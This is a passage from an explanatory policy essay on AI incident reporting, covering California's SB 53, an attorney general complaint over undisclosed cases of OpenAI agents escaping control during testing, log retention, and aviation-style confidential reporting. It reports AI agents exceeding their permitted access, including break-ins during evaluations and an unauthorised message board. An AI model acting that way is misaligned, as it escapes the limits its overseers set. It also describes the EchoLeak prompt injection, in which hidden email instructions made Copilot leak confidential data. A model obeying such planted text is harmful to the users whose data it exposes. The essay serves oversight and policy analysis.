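The public cannot tell whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53, because these reports are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) explained that legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The emergency office must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the reports. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates, shows no summary filed yet.

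Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. A lack of reports could mean that no incident met the threshold or that companies failed to report one that did. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is also unclear what consequences would follow from a report.

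California's attorney general learned more by investigating than OpenAI had disclosed. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

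If both figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. OpenAI did not necessarily conceal the most serious ones. Some of the unpublicised incidents may have been brief and harmless, and "lost control" could cover anything from an unauthorised web request to an attack on a server. But without a description of each incident, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had a good reason for leaving it out. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

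Public databases are a poor substitute for official reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined two of the best-known AI incident databases and found that both relied on voluntary submissions and offered no incentive to contribute. Four named people had submitted about half the entries in one. The databases shared only six data fields, so combining them would not give a much fuller picture.

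The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Duball describes as a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could check whether a company's incident records are complete, but a company can meet both deadlines without telling the public or a regulator about an incident.

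### What records an investigator needs

A reporting duty is of limited use if nobody can check the report. Ezell and colleagues describe three kinds of information that investigators need to explain an AI agent's behaviour.

Activity logs record everything that went into and came out of the agent, including the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, any web pages the agent read, its chain of thought and its actions. They should also cover the software around the model, such as filters that check its output. If an agent sends private data to a stranger, the logs can show whether it read a malicious instruction and whether a filter should have stopped it.

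System documentation explains how the developer built and changed the agent. A list of recent changes could show, for example, that a new problem began just after an update. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have access to the system itself in serious cases, so they can recreate the incident with the same version of the model. Anthropic needed this kind of access to rerun its own incidents, so an outsider with only the transcripts could not have rerun them.

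Information about tools covers which tools the agent could use and what happened when it used them. A browser, for instance, may have been logged in to an account or have items in a shopping basket. Investigators need to know this because the same command can be harmless in one account and expensive in another.

Different companies often hold these records. Suppose a shop runs a customer service agent on another company's model, and the agent wrongly cancels hundreds of orders. The shop, as deployer, probably has the customers' messages, its own instructions to the agent and the cancelled orders. The developer may be the only one with the full chain of thought, the details of a recent model update and the records of its internal filters. The shop could report how many orders it lost but might have to guess why. The developer may not know that anything went wrong until the shop complains.

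Ezell and colleagues apply their approach to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders could tell from public information that the assistant had failed to separate a stranger's instructions from the user's. But they could not tell whether it had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. They also could not check how well the fix worked. Answering these questions would require logs, reasoning records and details of Microsoft's defences.

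The logs may not last long enough. When Ezell and colleagues were writing in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in about seven months later because it had kept the records of its own tests. If it had happened in a customer's account with a 30-day limit, the evidence might have been deleted by February.

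Companies have good reasons to delete such data. Conversations with chatbots can contain medical problems, business secrets and other people's names, so a duty to keep every conversation indefinitely would make a data breach worse. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to ask for deletion, with exceptions such as legal claims.

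Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited initial period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. Developers could also keep records longer when an agent does risky work, such as handling money. This compromise is sensible, but it relies on someone noticing a problem before the initial period ends. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. A deployer whose logs are all on the developer's servers may therefore have little to keep.

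SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of certain published safety documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep agents' transcripts. A similar rule for incident records would help investigators more.

### Ranges, unchecked records and change logs

Companies could easily improve their reports by publishing a range for the likely total alongside the number of confirmed cases. This would not be a radical change, since the GDPR already asks for approximate numbers.

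The main objection to ranges is that they can be badly wrong when the first records are not typical. Journalists and claimants may also quote only the higher figure, and a nervous company could publish a range too wide to be useful. A regulator could discourage this by comparing ranges with final counts over time. Suppose a company says each range has a 90% chance of containing the final number. If its errors were independent, at least three misses in five reports would happen less than 1% of the time, so that record would show its ranges were too narrow. But most companies will have too few incidents for this check, so a regulator would need to compare many companies at once.

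It would often be more useful for a company to state what it has not checked. On July 28, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. That statement would have been much less reassuring if OpenAI had added that it had yet to search millions of other runs. Such a disclosure would take one sentence and no statistical work.

A company might object that such a list could help attackers by showing which systems it isn't watching. The company could deal with this by naming types of records and dates instead of particular servers. A harder problem is that companies don't always know what they have missed. In July, for example, Anthropic did not realise that a whole set of tests also had internet access. It could still have explained how it chose the 141,006 runs it searched, which would have given METR or Congress something specific to question.

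Companies could also keep a public log of each version of their account, with its date and the reason for any change. Readers of an old news story could then check whether the company had since revised the number. Cruise's leaders decided against correcting their statement partly because they feared that editing it would damage their credibility. If every company had to keep a log, corrections might look more routine.

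A log could lead companies to say less at first to avoid visible corrections later. It could also make a company that keeps investigating look worse than one that stops after its first report. That is a good reason to combine the log with a compulsory final report, so that a company doesn't appear to have been right just because it filed nothing further. California could begin by changing "may file an amended report" to "shall file an amended report".

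Arnold and Llerena would require reports of more kinds of incident, including some that cause no harm. They suggest that a company send only a simple notice at first, and details later, when a full report would interfere with the response to an incident. They would also let agencies demand information and adjust the rules as the technology changes. Companies could reasonably worry about confidentiality and the time reporting would take, so Arnold and Llerena suggest combining and anonymising some routine reports. But it is difficult to keep a company anonymous when only a few build the most advanced models.

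### How aviation protects early reports

Companies may admit less in early reports if opponents can quote those reports in court. Several US states have done this with OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Some laws offer limited protection. Under NIS2, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. Berman and Oberfield write that in New York a company can qualify its report by distinguishing what it controlled from what others controlled.

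In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same hill after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before publishing anything. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator, which could suspend their licences.

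A neutral body that takes reports about AI might have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff linked a security alert to agents in an evaluation and advised against stopping the test. An engineer who disagreed could have warned that body, which could have alerted other developers. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but mainly those responsible for managing the most serious risks. LawAI notes that the risk must at least threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Someone who had seen only an unauthorised message board might not have felt safe relying on the law's protection.

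If the protection were too broad, a company could report a dangerous product confidentially and then avoid paying victims for the harm. The aviation system partly addresses this by protecting the report and the person who made it while letting the authorities use other evidence. A law for AI companies could similarly keep an early report's tentative explanations out of court but leave the logs and internal messages available. It could also remove the protection from a company that knew its report was misleading, so that Cruise, for example, would have gained nothing by leaving out the dragging.

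### Who should investigate?

Aviation also separates the first account from the investigation. An American airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The board reads the recorders itself. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, which gives the early facts but no probable cause, and a final report one or two years later. The board is responsible for finding the cause and recommending improvements, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits over damages.

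Manufacturers and airlines help the board investigate because they know the equipment best. But they may not have lawyers or insurers represent them in the investigation, and they need permission to release information from it. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal Autopilot crash in California for publishing such information early. Tesla had said that the driver's hands were not on the wheel in the six seconds before impact. This was relevant, but the public learned about the driver's role in the crash long before the board had finished examining the role of the car.

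No comparable body investigates AI incidents in the United States. METR could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI invited it, on terms that excluded the company's safeguards and response. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

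A permanent investigator would need powers to obtain transcripts, interview staff and rerun the models. It would also need people who understand the systems, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may not have them. If the investigator kept all the evidence secret, the public might be little better informed. It could publish a redacted report and state what it had removed, as METR did, but the company would no longer make the final decision on redactions.

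The biggest difference from aviation is how quickly AI models are replaced. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a final report two years after a crash can still prevent many others. An AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then, so AI investigators would have to rely more on early factual reports, perhaps within a month, and update them as they learned more.

Even in aviation, regulators do not always act on an early report in time. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Investigators published a preliminary report the next month, which described how flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down, but regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after the same software repeatedly pushed its nose down.
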